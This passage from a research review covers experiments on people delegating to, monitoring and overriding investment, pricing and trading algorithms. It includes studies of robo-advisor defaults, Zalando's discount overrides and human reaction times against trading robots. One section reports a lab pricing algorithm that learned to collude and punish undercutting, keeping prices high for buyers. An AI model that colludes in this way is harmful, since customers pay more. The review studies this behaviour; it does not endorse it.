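The evidence suggests that people who initially turn down an algorithm do so more from a general wish to decide for themselves than from distrust of algorithms in particular. This wish explains why people also turn down human experts, and why reluctance to use an algorithm largely disappeared in the Mannheim experiment, where nobody could invest for themselves. Distrust helps to explain which people refuse, and it may matter more when they could lose money. Being willing to blame others seems mainly to make people more likely to delegate.

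People will give up some control if they get enough in return. Schaap ran three experiments with 841 people on delegation in finance and dating, and found limited evidence that they avoid algorithms by default. Their choices depended on both the control they lost and the benefits they gained. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, a summary of research at a Swiss economics institute, reports that most people delegated choices between lotteries from the start when the algorithm maximised the expected payoff. Fewer did so when it tried to imitate their earlier choices. This is hard to reconcile with the autonomy explanation, because an algorithm that follows a person's preferences might seem to take less away from her.

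A little control may be enough to persuade some people to use an algorithm. Gubaydullina, Judek and Lorenz (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, found that people used an algorithm more readily when they could make limited changes to its output. Letting people influence its input helped less. In the Pisa experiment, though, the option to override the algorithm had at most a small effect on adoption.

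These results do not explain why supervisors halt or override an algorithm they have already accepted, because the Swedish clients chose only once, before seeing any outcomes, and could not intervene afterwards. A person who likes to make the decisions may never start an algorithm, and someone who is happy to delegate may panic after the first loss.

Studies of repeated choices suggest that results matter more at this later stage. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes games in which people delegated to an AI again if doing so had paid off, and delegated less if they had earned more by playing themselves. Ortner gave people algorithmic advice in Rock–Paper–Scissors and found that they often used it too little, particularly after early errors, as would be expected if they distrusted it. The Mannheim investors switched agents about twice each, roughly twice as often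 as the agents' accumulated earnings justified. But they moved to the algorithm about as often as they left it, and were no more put off by its mistakes than by the human manager's.

People might still halt or override algorithms partly because they want to decide for themselves. Participants in Asparouhova and colleagues' bubble market used robots heavily and halted most of them, but everyone who halted a robot also got to decide what to do next. An experiment could separate the wish to decide from the wish for protection against a robot's mistakes by giving the stop button to another competent participant. Supervisors who only want protection should accept this, while those who want to decide for themselves should still ask for their own button.

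## Advice or automatic execution: what the default does

A person has the final decision whether an algorithm only gives advice or acts unless overridden, so the difference should matter only when she does nothing. The default is what happens in that case. Research on American workplace pensions had already found that defaults strongly affect how much people save, largely because of inertia, the tendency to leave things as they are.

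Lambrecht and colleagues tested both arrangements in a ten-week investment experiment and published their planned analysis in advance. They invited a group of 1,000 people that resembled the UK population in age and income, and 742 of them invested. Each participant started with £50 and could change their portfolio once a week between May and July 2022. At the end, the researchers paid 100 randomly chosen participants the full value of their portfolios.

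One group of 256 people invested alone. Another 242 received a recommended portfolio every week but had to enter it themselves. For the remaining 244, the algorithm invested the money automatically unless they overrode it. Lambrecht and colleagues call this automatic version a "hard" robo-advisor and the advice-only version a "soft" one. The term "hard" can mislead because other studies use it for algorithms that users cannot override, while these participants could change everything.

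The offer of an algorithm did not attract more people to the market. About 80 per cent signed up in each group.

### The investor's task

Each week, one of three equally likely states occurred and determined what every asset paid. The table shows what £1 invested in an asset was worth the following week.

| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cash) | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | Week 1 |
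| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | Week 1 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | Week 4 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | Week 7 |

Cash lost a tenth of its value every week, so £50 left in cash for all ten weeks shrank to £17.43. B and C kept their value on average but were extremely risky.

From week 4, investors could reduce this risk by hedging, which here means holding equal amounts of B and C. A pound in B alone grows in only one of the three states. A pound split equally between B and C pays the same on average but becomes £1.45 in two of the three states, so anyone who wants to limit risk should hold both.

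Asset D pays less in every state than a mixture of 40 per cent cash, 30 per cent B and 30 per cent C, which turns £1 into £1.23 in the first two states and £0.42 in the third. But D pays more than any other single asset in two of the three states, so it looks attractive to someone who compares the assets one at a time.

### Fitting the portfolio to the person

The right amount of cash depends on how much risk a person is willing to take. Before the market opened, everyone chose one of five small lotteries, each with two equally likely prizes. The researchers converted the choice into a number, γ, which is higher for people who dislike risk more, and the algorithm used γ to calculate the best portfolio.

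| Lottery chosen | γ | Cash, weeks 1–3 | Cash, weeks 4–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.95 for certain | 3 | 98% | 93% |
| £0.80 or £1.13 | 2 | 97% | 89% |
| £0.70 or £1.30 | 0.8 | 92% | 76% |
| £0.40 or £1.80 | 0.2 | 66% | 19% |
| £0.05 or £2.08 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The rest went into B, and from week 4 it was split equally between B and C. On average, participants' choices fell between the second and third lotteries.

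These proportions shift after every draw, and restoring them is called rebalancing. Suppose someone who chose the third lottery has £50 in week 5. She should hold £38 in cash and £6 each in B and C. If state 1 comes up, she has £34.20 in cash, £16.80 in B and £0.60 in C, or £51.60 in total. About a third of her money is now in B, and her hedge has almost disappeared. To restore the proportions, she has to sell £10.61 of B, then put £5.59 into C and £5.02 into cash.

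If she leaves the portfolio alone, she will have £77.88, £34.14 or £32.52 a week later, depending on the state. If she rebalances, she will have £53.25 in either of the first two states and £36.53 in the third. The averages are almost the same, at about £48, but without rebalancing she takes more risk, which she never chose to do.

### How the three groups did

| | Alone | Advice only | Automatic unless overridden |
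|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Portfolios rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Portfolios correctly hedged | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Investors holding only cash in week 10 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 0.4% |
| Investors visiting the site in week 10 | 35.9% | 42.4% | 55.8% |
| Average loss compared with the best portfolio | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

The last row uses the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum a person would value as highly as a gamble. For someone with a γ of 2, a coin toss between £40 and £60 is worth £48, so she would give up as much as £2 of the £50 average payment to avoid the risk. In the rebalancing example, the rebalanced portfolio is worth £47.11 to its owner and the neglected one £44.95, although the neglected one pays slightly more on average.

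Lambrecht and colleagues calculated the certainty equivalent of each week's portfolio per pound invested and multiplied the ten results together. A participant's loss is

50 × (product for the best portfolios − product for her actual portfolios).

As in most such experiments, the algorithm's portfolio was by definition the best one, so anyone who always followed it lost nothing. People with the automatic version lost £7.45 (15 per cent of the initial £50) less than people who invested alone.

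### Where the losses came from

Lambrecht and colleagues emphasise that the automatic version kept people from moving entirely into cash. But that mistake was fairly cheap for cautious investors, because the algorithm itself would have kept most of their money in cash. By the paper's formula, holding only cash for all ten weeks would have cost someone who chose the second lottery about 80 pence and someone who chose the third about £2.10. Only the few people with a strong taste for risk had much to lose by avoiding the other assets.

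The average loss of £10 among people who invested alone therefore probably came mostly from taking too much risk or not hedging. Inertia contributed when people bought B or C and then let the portfolio drift. It did little harm to cautious people who stayed in cash, where the money started for everyone without the automatic version.

The size of the benefit also depends heavily on γ. Under the formula, putting everything into B and C for a single week after week 4 counts as a loss of about £13 for a person who chose the second lottery, but only about 20 pence for one who chose the fourth. The researchers inferred each person's attitude to risk from one choice with less than £2.10 at stake, and some participants may have felt differently about a £50 portfolio that they had roughly a one-in-seven chance of keeping. For them, a supposed mistake may have been the choice they wanted. The results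 on asset D do not have this problem, because nobody should prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk.

### Separating advice from execution

Advice alone reduced the average loss by £4.63, and automatic execution reduced it by another £2.82, so advice accounts for about 62 per cent of the total reduction.

The contributions of advice and automatic execution varied by task. Advice accounted for nearly all of the improvement in avoiding D, which people could do by taking no action. Automatic execution accounted for roughly two-thirds of the improvement in rebalancing and hedging, which require action almost every week. A large share was almost inevitable, since the algorithm rebalanced and hedged for people who never visited the site.

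The default also affected people who did visit. In a 2023 working paper on the same experiment, Lambrecht and colleagues counted how often each portfolio came within 10 per cent of the recommended amounts. People who received only advice followed the recommendation in 25 per cent of all weeks and 44 per cent of the weeks when they visited. For people with the automatic version, the figures were 82 per cent of all weeks and 71 per cent of the weeks when they visited. The visitors in the two groups may have been different kinds of people, but inertia among absent investors cannot explain the whole gap.

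Some of the rest may be due to effort. People with the automatic version could accept the recommendation on the screen, while people who got only advice had to enter the amounts by hand. Testing an advice-only version with an accept button would have shown how much of the £2.82 came from this extra effort.

Effort also complicates a study of how people obtain advice. In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2023) ran two experiments in which participants traded six assets for ten rounds and had to carry out all recommendations themselves. In the first, half of the 195 participants could ask a chatbot what to buy and sell. This group earned an average of 2,137 points, compared with 2,060 for the others, and had a disposition effect of −0.07, compared with 0.06. The best strategy would have produced about −0.45, so the group used only part of the available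 help. Twenty of the 96 people with the chatbot never asked it for advice.

The second experiment, with 407 people, compared the chatbot with a plain button that gave the same advice. Some participants had to request the advice, while others received it automatically at the start of each round.

| | Chatbot, on request | Button, on request | Chatbot, automatic | Plain display, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
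| Times advice appeared | 3.1 | 5.5 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Disposition effect | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| Final portfolio (points) | 2,118 | 2,097 | 2,126 | 2,143 |

Almost 30 per cent of people with the chatbot never requested advice, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with the button. Back and colleagues suggest that asking a human-like advisor for help makes people feel less independent. They doubt that effort explains the difference, because the total number of messages to the chatbot, including small talk, was about the same as the number of button presses. But one group had to type a request while the other only had to click, so the experiment cannot rule out effort. The effect of the human-like design on the disposition effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

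Automatic advice appeared two to three times as often as advice on request, but final portfolios were only slightly larger with it, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Showing people a recommendation evidently achieves less than carrying it out for them. This comparison is rough because luck moves individual results by around 15 per cent, which makes a difference of a few per cent hard to detect.

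### When waiting for approval costs little

The French robo-advisor that Bianchi described in his interview emails savers when their portfolio has drifted too far from its target, then waits for them to approve a correction. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) found that savers rebalanced after only 44 per cent of these alerts. They responded to 22.5 per cent of alerts when share prices were falling and 48 per cent at other times.

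This inaction cost savers surprisingly little on average. Bianchi and Brière calculated that savers' returns would have been only about 0.05 percentage points a year higher if the robot had rebalanced immediately. (The paper's introduction gives 0.025.) The effect varied widely between savers. Automatic rebalancing would have added at least 2.9 points a year for one saver in twenty and subtracted at least 1.3 points for another one in twenty.

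The British and French results differ mainly because the British portfolios were far more volatile. In the British experiment, an asset could nearly triple or lose 90 per cent of its value in a week, so the mix of assets in an unattended portfolio soon changed drastically. The French savers held about 22 per cent of their money in shares, and their portfolios drifted far enough to trigger an alert in fewer than one month in eleven. The studies also use different measures, since Bianchi and Brière compare returns without accounting for the harm of carrying unwanted risk. Executing trades by default is therefore most valuable when conditions change quickly relative to how often people pay attention.

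### Who overrode the algorithm, and when

In the British experiment, people with the automatic version had the least need to visit the site but visited it most often. In about two-thirds of cases they came to check their portfolio or confirm the algorithm's choice, and in the other third they changed that choice.

These changes did not help. In about 10 per cent of all weeks, people overrode the algorithm and moved to a portfolio with a lower certainty equivalent. The whole £2.55 loss in this group came from overrides. A version that did not allow overrides would have saved the full £10, so the freedom to override reduced the possible benefit by about a quarter. In Gaudeul and Giannetti's Pisa experiment, the reduction was 44 per cent.

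Overrides became larger after state 3, when every risky asset had lost money. The draws were independent, so the algorithm's advice was as good as before, but people may have blamed the algorithm for the loss. In the earlier working paper, state 3 reduced the chance that people would keep following the algorithm from one week to the next by about 6 to 10 percentage points. People who received only advice showed no clear reaction of this kind.

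Overrides also increased when asset D became available. One participant was paying close attention but wrongly told the researchers by email that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices." The participant said they would overrule the algorithm unless its choice changed.

### What a confirmation shows

Lambrecht and colleagues interpret the frequent visits as monitoring. A supervisor who looks at a recommendation and approves it may have compared it with her own judgement, or she may have clicked to get rid of a weekly reminder. The two look the same in the data because the recommendation was always right, so even careful participants ended up confirming it. Participants would also have found it hard to check the algorithm. They knew that it took account of their lottery choice, but the researchers did not tell them how it calculated a portfolio.

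An experiment could test this by slipping in an obviously bad recommendation, such as a large purchase of asset D, and counting how many people confirm it. No study covered here does this, but two field experiments give some idea of how much thought people put into an approval.

In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026), a French robo-advisor showed a random half of its prospective clients a chart of the main reasons for the risk level it recommended. Across 4,645 contracts, the chart did not make people more likely to accept the recommendation. Perhaps few of them weighed the reasons, but the chart described a typical client with the same risk level, so it may have told them little about their own case. First-time users accepted more often than returning users, and people on phones accepted more often than people on desktop computers. Quick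 approval on a small screen could explain the difference between devices, but the study did not assign devices at random.

*FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test at a Chinese robo-advisor whose clients accept or reject each proposed trade. The experiment randomly reversed the order of the answers in the questionnaire that measures clients' attitude to risk. People tend to pick answers near the top of a list. When the most risk-tolerant answers came first, 57 per cent of clients landed in the highest risk category, compared with 48 per cent when the most cautious came first. The algorithm therefore relied on distorted measures of what thousands of clients wanted.

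The distortion also affected their investments. Among clients who bought the robot's products, those who saw the boldest answers first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into its riskiest strategy, when the average purchase was 27,840 yuan. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and part of the effect may come from a rule that restricts the riskiest products to clients in the highest category. But clients who saw the boldest answers first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any of the robot's products. Yan and colleagues think that some of them rejected the proposed strategy as too risky. If so, requiring approval stopped some unsuitable investments, but other clients still approved portfolios that would have been safer with a different questionnaire layout.

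## Professionals with the final say in banking and pricing

In the trading experiments, most of the people who could override an algorithm were students or members of the public, and the algorithm was designed to be right. Studies of investment advice and product pricing fill part of this gap, although none involves live trading. One tested bankers at a German savings bank, and another tested managers who set discounts at the online fashion retailer Zalando. A third study let people in a laboratory override an algorithm that had learned its own pricing strategy.

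### When an override should help

A supervisor can improve on a good algorithm only if she knows something relevant that is missing from its data and can distinguish the cases where this knowledge matters from those where she simply disagrees. For example, a fashion manager may notice that a style of boot is becoming less popular before the sales figures show it. She should then cut the price of those boots and leave the algorithm's other prices alone.

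People who do have useful knowledge may still apply it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that they average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know anything extra. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units, a manager expects 140, and she always settles on the midpoint, 120. Her forecast will be 20 units too low if she has news that the algorithm lacks and sales reach 140, and 20 units too high if she only has a hunch and sales come to 100.

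*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues that found people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable.

A supervisor may also overestimate how much she adds. If she and an algorithm both rate a borrower as risky because of his low income, their agreement confirms very little because both used the same fact. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the value of combining a person with an algorithm depends on how much their information overlaps and whether the person takes that overlap into account.

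One way to reduce the overlap is to withhold data from the algorithm. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), the algorithm used only past records, while the workers also knew about current concerns. The workers and the algorithm complemented each other, and the researchers think this division of information may have contributed.

### Bankers who saw the same facts as the algorithm

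For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a savings bank that was considering offering its customers personal loans as an investment. A customer would earn interest if the borrower repaid and lose the money if the borrower defaulted. The researchers trained a neural network on more than a million past loans from a lending platform, using seven facts about each loan, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. The network correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73 per cent of the loans left out of its training.

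Twenty-seven bankers then assessed ten loans each from a set of 24, using the same seven facts. They first gave a risk rating and a recommendation on their own. Then they saw the algorithm's risk rating and made their final recommendation. The researchers picked one recommendation from each stage at random and paid 10 euros for each correct one.

Seeing the algorithm's rating led the bankers to agree with it more often. Their recommendations matched the algorithm's in 58.5 per cent of cases before they saw the rating and 70 per cent afterwards, so their final advice still differed in about 80 of the 270 cases.

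According to the paper's abstract, giving the banker the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the algorithm's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. The bankers therefore did not greatly damage the advice, and they are unlikely to have improved it much.

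A loss of 3 points over 270 cases means that when the bankers disagreed with the algorithm, they were right about 36 times and wrong about 44 times, or right in 45 per cent of disagreements. If an algorithm is right in 70 per cent of cases, someone who overrides it at random will be right in only 30 per cent. So the bankers seem to have had some sense of where the algorithm was weak, though not enough to gain from overriding it.

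Some of the disagreements may have been accidental. The bankers never saw whether the algorithm recommended investing, so they had to judge for themselves whether the interest rate made up for the risk.

The researchers later showed ten of the loans to customers, using the bankers' most common advice on each. This advice differed from the algorithm's recommendation on two loans. The algorithm had recommended a loan of 5,000 euros to a care worker who earned 25,000 a year, but the bankers rejected it. It had rejected a loan of 30,000 euros to an engineer who earned 97,200, but the bankers recommended it. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers were wrong to overrule the algorithm on the first loan and right to on the second. The bankers and the algorithm each got seven of the ten right.

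### Why customers followed the banker

Yang and colleagues tested the advice on 130 of the bank's customers. Each customer decided whether to invest 100 euros in each loan, once before and once after receiving advice. One group learned that the advice came from an algorithm. A second group learned that it came from a banker who had worked with an algorithm. A third group received the same advice as the second but learned only that it came from a banker.

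On the four loans where the algorithm and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it in 68 per cent of cases when they thought it came from the algorithm alone, and in 79 per cent when a banker had worked with the algorithm. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after controlling for differences in the advice. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice roughly as often as those who knew the banker had used an algorithm.

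In an online experiment with 87 people, Yang and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and described it as correct about 70 per cent of the time. People followed it about 7 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. They do not seem to have expected better predictions from a banker, since they had guessed beforehand that bankers would be right less than 70 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the effect to emotional trust, especially among people who were unsure of their own decisions. A human's approval can therefore make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate, which would hurt customers when the advice is bad.

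The paper reports that customers' payoffs were 45 per cent higher with a banker involved, but this figure is a poor guide to the gain in money. The researchers compared the logarithms of payoffs, which give heavy weight to avoiding a total loss. If 8 in every 100 decisions changed from losing the whole 100 euros to keeping it, the measure would show a rise of about 45 per cent, although the average gain would be only 8 euros. Across all three groups, the average payoff fell from 115 euros before the advice to 111 after it, probably partly because both the algorithm and the bankers advised against a loan that would have turned 100 euros into 231.

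### Managers who overrode prices at Zalando

Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product at 15 discount levels. Every week, it picks a discount of up to 70 per cent for each country. Category managers, who each specialise in one part of the range, can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested these overrides in two field experiments by blocking a random selection of them. Overrides affected about 7 per cent of the company's daily prices and 15 per cent of its revenue.

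The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it shows up in the algorithm's data. But a manager sets a single discount for a product across all countries, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. A manager who is right to discount a jacket in one country may therefore cut its price needlessly in all the others.

The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit business risk, the researchers included only the half of overrides that looked worst for profit margins in the company's own forecasts. The managers did not know about the experiment. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. Both experiments randomised similar products together, because the price of one boot affects sales of another.

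The table shows what happened to products that managers had tried to discount when the researchers blocked the override.

| | First experiment (worst forecasts only) | Second experiment, all overrides | Second experiment, worse half by forecast | Second experiment, better half by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | +15% | +15% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
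| Profit | +237% | −13% | +11% | −32% |

The rise of 237 per cent is so large partly because it is measured from a small base. With the managers' discounts in place, one half of the products in the first experiment made a profit and the other half made a loss, so the two partly cancelled out.

It is unclear whether overrides as a whole raised profit in the second experiment, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of blocking them all runs from a 29 per cent fall in profit to a 4 per cent rise. The overrides with better forecasts clearly helped, since profit was about a third lower without them. Blocking the worse half raised profit by 11 per cent, which could be due to chance.

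The worse half of the overrides in the second experiment should resemble those in the first, yet blocking them raised profit far less. The size of the discounts may be one reason. Blocking raised prices by 36 per cent in the first experiment and only 15 per cent in the second, so the managers' price cuts must have been much deeper in the first.

Huelden and colleagues suggest blocking the overrides with poor forecasts and allowing the rest. The results of the second experiment imply that this would have raised profit on the overridden products by about 5 per cent, though the estimate is also consistent with no gain. That experiment therefore supports keeping the good overrides more strongly than it supports blocking the bad ones, while the first experiment strongly supports blocking the worst.

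Two weeks may also be too short to judge a discount fairly. Managers sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock. When the researchers blocked these cuts, the company sold far fewer units and may have had to sell the rest more cheaply at the end of the season. If so, the profit figures understate how well the managers did.

The managers seem to have had useful knowledge without being able to tell reliably when to use it. But this knowledge may not explain all the successful overrides. The company limits how far the algorithm can change a price in one week, to prevent large changes based on uncertain forecasts. Managers can exceed these limits, and some of their overrides may have worked because they could make larger changes. This would also help explain why the company's own forecasts could be used to identify the better overrides in advance.

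*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* reports a field experiment at an aluminium retailer. For new quotes, each salesperson saw the price given by a model of their own past pricing. Profit on these quotes was 11 per cent higher than in a control group. The paper attributes the gain to more consistent pricing, which outweighed the loss of the salespeople's private knowledge. Its calculations also suggest that salespeople still earn more than the model on unusual or complex quotes. A firm could therefore set a rule that sends such quotes to people, so that salespeople would not have to decide when to override the model.

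### Overriding an algorithm that had learned to collude

Sellers collude when they keep prices high together instead of competing. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, gave people an algorithm that was good at colluding and let some of them override it. Their 300 participants played sellers in two laboratories in Germany.

Each market had two sellers with the same product and no costs. Sixty simulated buyers would each pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper seller. If both sellers charged 4, they split the buyers and each earned 30 × 4 = 120 per round. A seller who cut her price to 3 took all the buyers and earned 180, while the other earned nothing. Participants played five games against changing opponents, and each game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round.

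The algorithm had learned its strategy in simulations against other algorithms. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 in the previous round or both had charged 1. Otherwise it charged 1, which punished anyone who undercut it. A seller who undercut it earned 180 in that round and at most 30 in the next, for a total of at most 210, compared with 240 for charging 4 in both rounds. The algorithm did not keep learning during the experiment, so participants faced a fixed rule, which they had practised against.

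A third of the participants set all their prices by hand. Another third could hand over a whole game to a locked version of the algorithm. The rest could use an overridable version, which filled in a price each round that they could accept or change. The table shows the lower of the two sellers' prices, which is what buyers paid.

| | By hand | Locked algorithm available | Overridable algorithm available |
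|---|---|---|---|
| Average share who used the algorithm | – | 53% | 82% |
| Average price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average price, final game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |
| Average price, all rounds | 2.77 | 2.95 | 2.21 |

People used the algorithm much more when they could override it, whereas in the Pisa trading experiment an override button had at most a small effect. But people who accepted the overridable version could still ignore every price it suggested. Use of both versions declined over the five games.

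According to the paper's abstract, prices were lower with either version of the algorithm than without one. This is true of the final game, but over all rounds only the overridable version lowered prices significantly. The locked version raised prices in the first game.

Overrides broke up the collusion partly because people disliked the punishment. Suppose both sellers use the overridable algorithm and one cuts her price from 4 to 3. As punishment, the algorithm suggests 1 to both. If both accept, it suggests 4 again in the next round. But if one seller charges 3, hoping to raise prices again, the two prices do not match, and the algorithm suggests 1 again. When it suggested 1, participants charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases, depending on the game. One run of punishment suggestions lasted 21 rounds. Participants also often charged less than the suggested 4, which started new punishments.

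The locked version failed for a different reason. When both sellers used it, the price stayed at 4, but often only one did. In 44 of 127 such markets, the other seller repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then charged 1 to restart cooperation. This strategy earns the undercutting seller an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating, but it leaves the algorithm's user with only 15. Normann and colleagues think these sellers cared more about beating their opponent than about their own earnings. Being undercut probably also discouraged users from choosing the algorithm again.

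Participants who overrode the algorithm had little private information to justify doing so. They might have worked out whether the other seller was also using the algorithm, since its rule responds only to the last round's prices. But in the version that allowed overrides, they put the chance of this at 59 per cent on average when it was true and 46 per cent when it was false, so they could barely tell the difference.

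### Gains for customers and losses for firms

The overrides that reduced sellers' earnings saved buyers the same amount. All 60 buyers purchase at any price up to 4 and production costs nothing, so a lower price only moves money from sellers to buyers. In the final game, buyers paid about 187 per round (60 × 3.12) when people set prices by hand and 133 (60 × 2.22) when the overridable algorithm was available. Buyers saved 54 per round, and each seller earned 27 less.

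If both sellers had accepted every suggestion, the price would have stayed at 4. From a firm's point of view, the participants supervised poorly because they ruined a profitable strategy. A competition authority would welcome the same result because collusion makes customers pay more, although the participants were not trying to protect anyone.

The managers at Zalando also lowered prices for customers, sometimes at the firm's expense. A firm that screens overrides by their forecast effect on profit may therefore block some that benefit its customers. If the firm's algorithm had learned to collude, the screen could block the overrides that would lower prices.

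## Whether a person can step in when markets are fast and agents autonomous

Zalando's algorithm sets discounts once a week, so a manager who disagrees with one has time to think. Some trading robots act several times a second. To stop one, a supervisor has to notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, all while the robot keeps trading.

### How many orders go out before a person can act

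Suppose a maker robot keeps selling an asset at 5.10 after good news has raised its value to 6.00. It loses 0.90 per unit until its supervisor stops it. *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2013) cites an estimate that even at their quickest, people need about a second to notice a signal and physically respond. Judgements take longer. In *Speed Traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) gave students two minutes to pick the largest of three numbers as many times as they could, and they averaged 31 correct answers, or about one every four seconds.

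The supervisor might therefore take 1 second to notice the price jump, 4 to see that her robot's price is out of date, 4 to decide to halt it and 1 to click the button. The table shows how much money those ten seconds cost if the robot sells one unit at a time and another trader accepts each offer immediately.

| Time between the robot's orders | Orders in 10 seconds | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100 | 90.00 |
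| 1 second | 10 | 9.00 |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 1.80 |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0.90 |

Ten seconds is quick, and it assumes that she was watching. If she looks at the screen only once a minute, the fastest robot will sell another 300 units, on average, before she notices.

A limit on the robot's sales protects the supervisor better than reacting quickly does. If the robot needs new permission after selling 20 units, it can lose at most 18.00, no matter when she checks. But the limit also stops the robot after 20 good trades, so she either misses profits or has to give more approvals.

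Some price swings end before anyone could respond. Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 crashes and spikes in stock prices between 2006 and 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds and moved the price by more than 0.8 per cent (described in Cartlidge and Cliff, 2018, *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*).

Other emergencies are slower. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 7 per cent in five minutes, then recovered most of the loss over the next 20. Five minutes is enough for 30 interventions of ten seconds each. The difficulty was diagnosing the fall, because a supervisor who sold at the bottom would have missed the recovery. Intervening quickly may even make prices less stable, as it perhaps did in one session of Asparouhova and colleagues' bubble market, where prices swung widely while people rapidly replaced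 their robots.

### Trading against faster robots

Johnson and colleagues argued that below about one second, robots trade only with each other because people are too slow to take part. Cartlidge and Cliff looked for this shift to robot-only trading in the laboratory. They ran 24 ten-minute markets, each with six students and six robots, and excluded one from the analysis because a student's screen had crashed. Each student had a robot counterpart with identical orders to fill. The robots learned from recent trades how much profit to give up for a better chance of trading.

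The researchers varied how long the robots paused between actions, from 0.1 to 10 seconds. If speed made no difference, about half of all trades should have been between two people or between two robots.

| Robots' sleep time | Markets | Trades between two people or two robots | People's profit | Robots' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
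| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% | 97.2% | 99.0% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

Profits are a percentage of what each group would have earned had every trade taken place at the equilibrium price.

The share of trades between a person and a robot differed clearly from half only in markets with the fastest robots. Even there it was 41.5 per cent, far from the complete separation that Johnson and colleagues described. People and robots had the same orders to fill, so trades between two robots probably made up about 29 per cent of the total, compared with an expected 25 per cent.

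The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests. Only 24 students took part, in four groups that each traded six times, so the markets were not independent. The robots also woke early when a new order or trade arrived, so the slow ones were sometimes faster than labelled.

Being slower cost people little, as they earned at least 97 per cent of the available profit at every robot speed. Overall efficiency stayed between 98.1 and 98.4 per cent in these 23 markets, although the 2018 chapter warns that faster robots can make markets less efficient.

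Peng and colleagues found that speed can even hurt a trading robot's performance. They recruited 746 students at Wuhan University and tested 17 versions of a market, running nearly all of them eight times. The robots used the adaptive Zero-Intelligence-Plus algorithm, with fast ones acting about once a second and slow ones about once every five seconds.

In balanced markets, with three people and three robots on each side, fast robots captured 50.0 per cent of the possible gains from trade and people captured 49.0 per cent. When the robots were slow, people captured 51.1 per cent and the robots 47.3 per cent. The fast robots acted five times as often as the slow ones, but their share was less than 3 percentage points higher. They did better than people as buyers but worse as sellers.

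The fast robots generally did worse than both people and slow robots when all the robots were on one side of the market, or when there were only one or two sellers. A single seller who holds out for 305 instead of the competitive price of 260 can still sell 18 units and gains another 18 × 45 = 810. The fast robots may have done worse because a robot that tries to trade every second may lower its price several times before a buyer responds once. The researchers credit the slow robots' patience.

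In both experiments the researchers controlled the robots, so the results show how much a slow reaction costs a person who trades against robots. Neither experiment tested how fast a person could stop her own robot, where a delay costs more because the robot is trading with her money.

### Attention and automation bias

Quick reactions don't help a supervisor who is not paying attention, or who trusts the robot so much that she explains away warning signs. The second problem is an example of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

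A search of preprints found no experiments on attention or automation bias in simulated trading. The search was narrow and did not separately cover studies of alarms or emergency stops, so relevant work may exist.

The experiments on overriding algorithms do not fill the gap. In Gaudeul and Giannetti's Pisa market, for example, the trading algorithm was right by design, so the experiment could not reveal automation bias, in which a supervisor goes along with an algorithm that is wrong. A suitable experiment would make a robot malfunction at a random moment and record when its owner first looked at it, identified the fault and stopped it. Comparing groups with and without an alarm would show which of these steps the alarm speeds up.

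### Agents that are harder to predict

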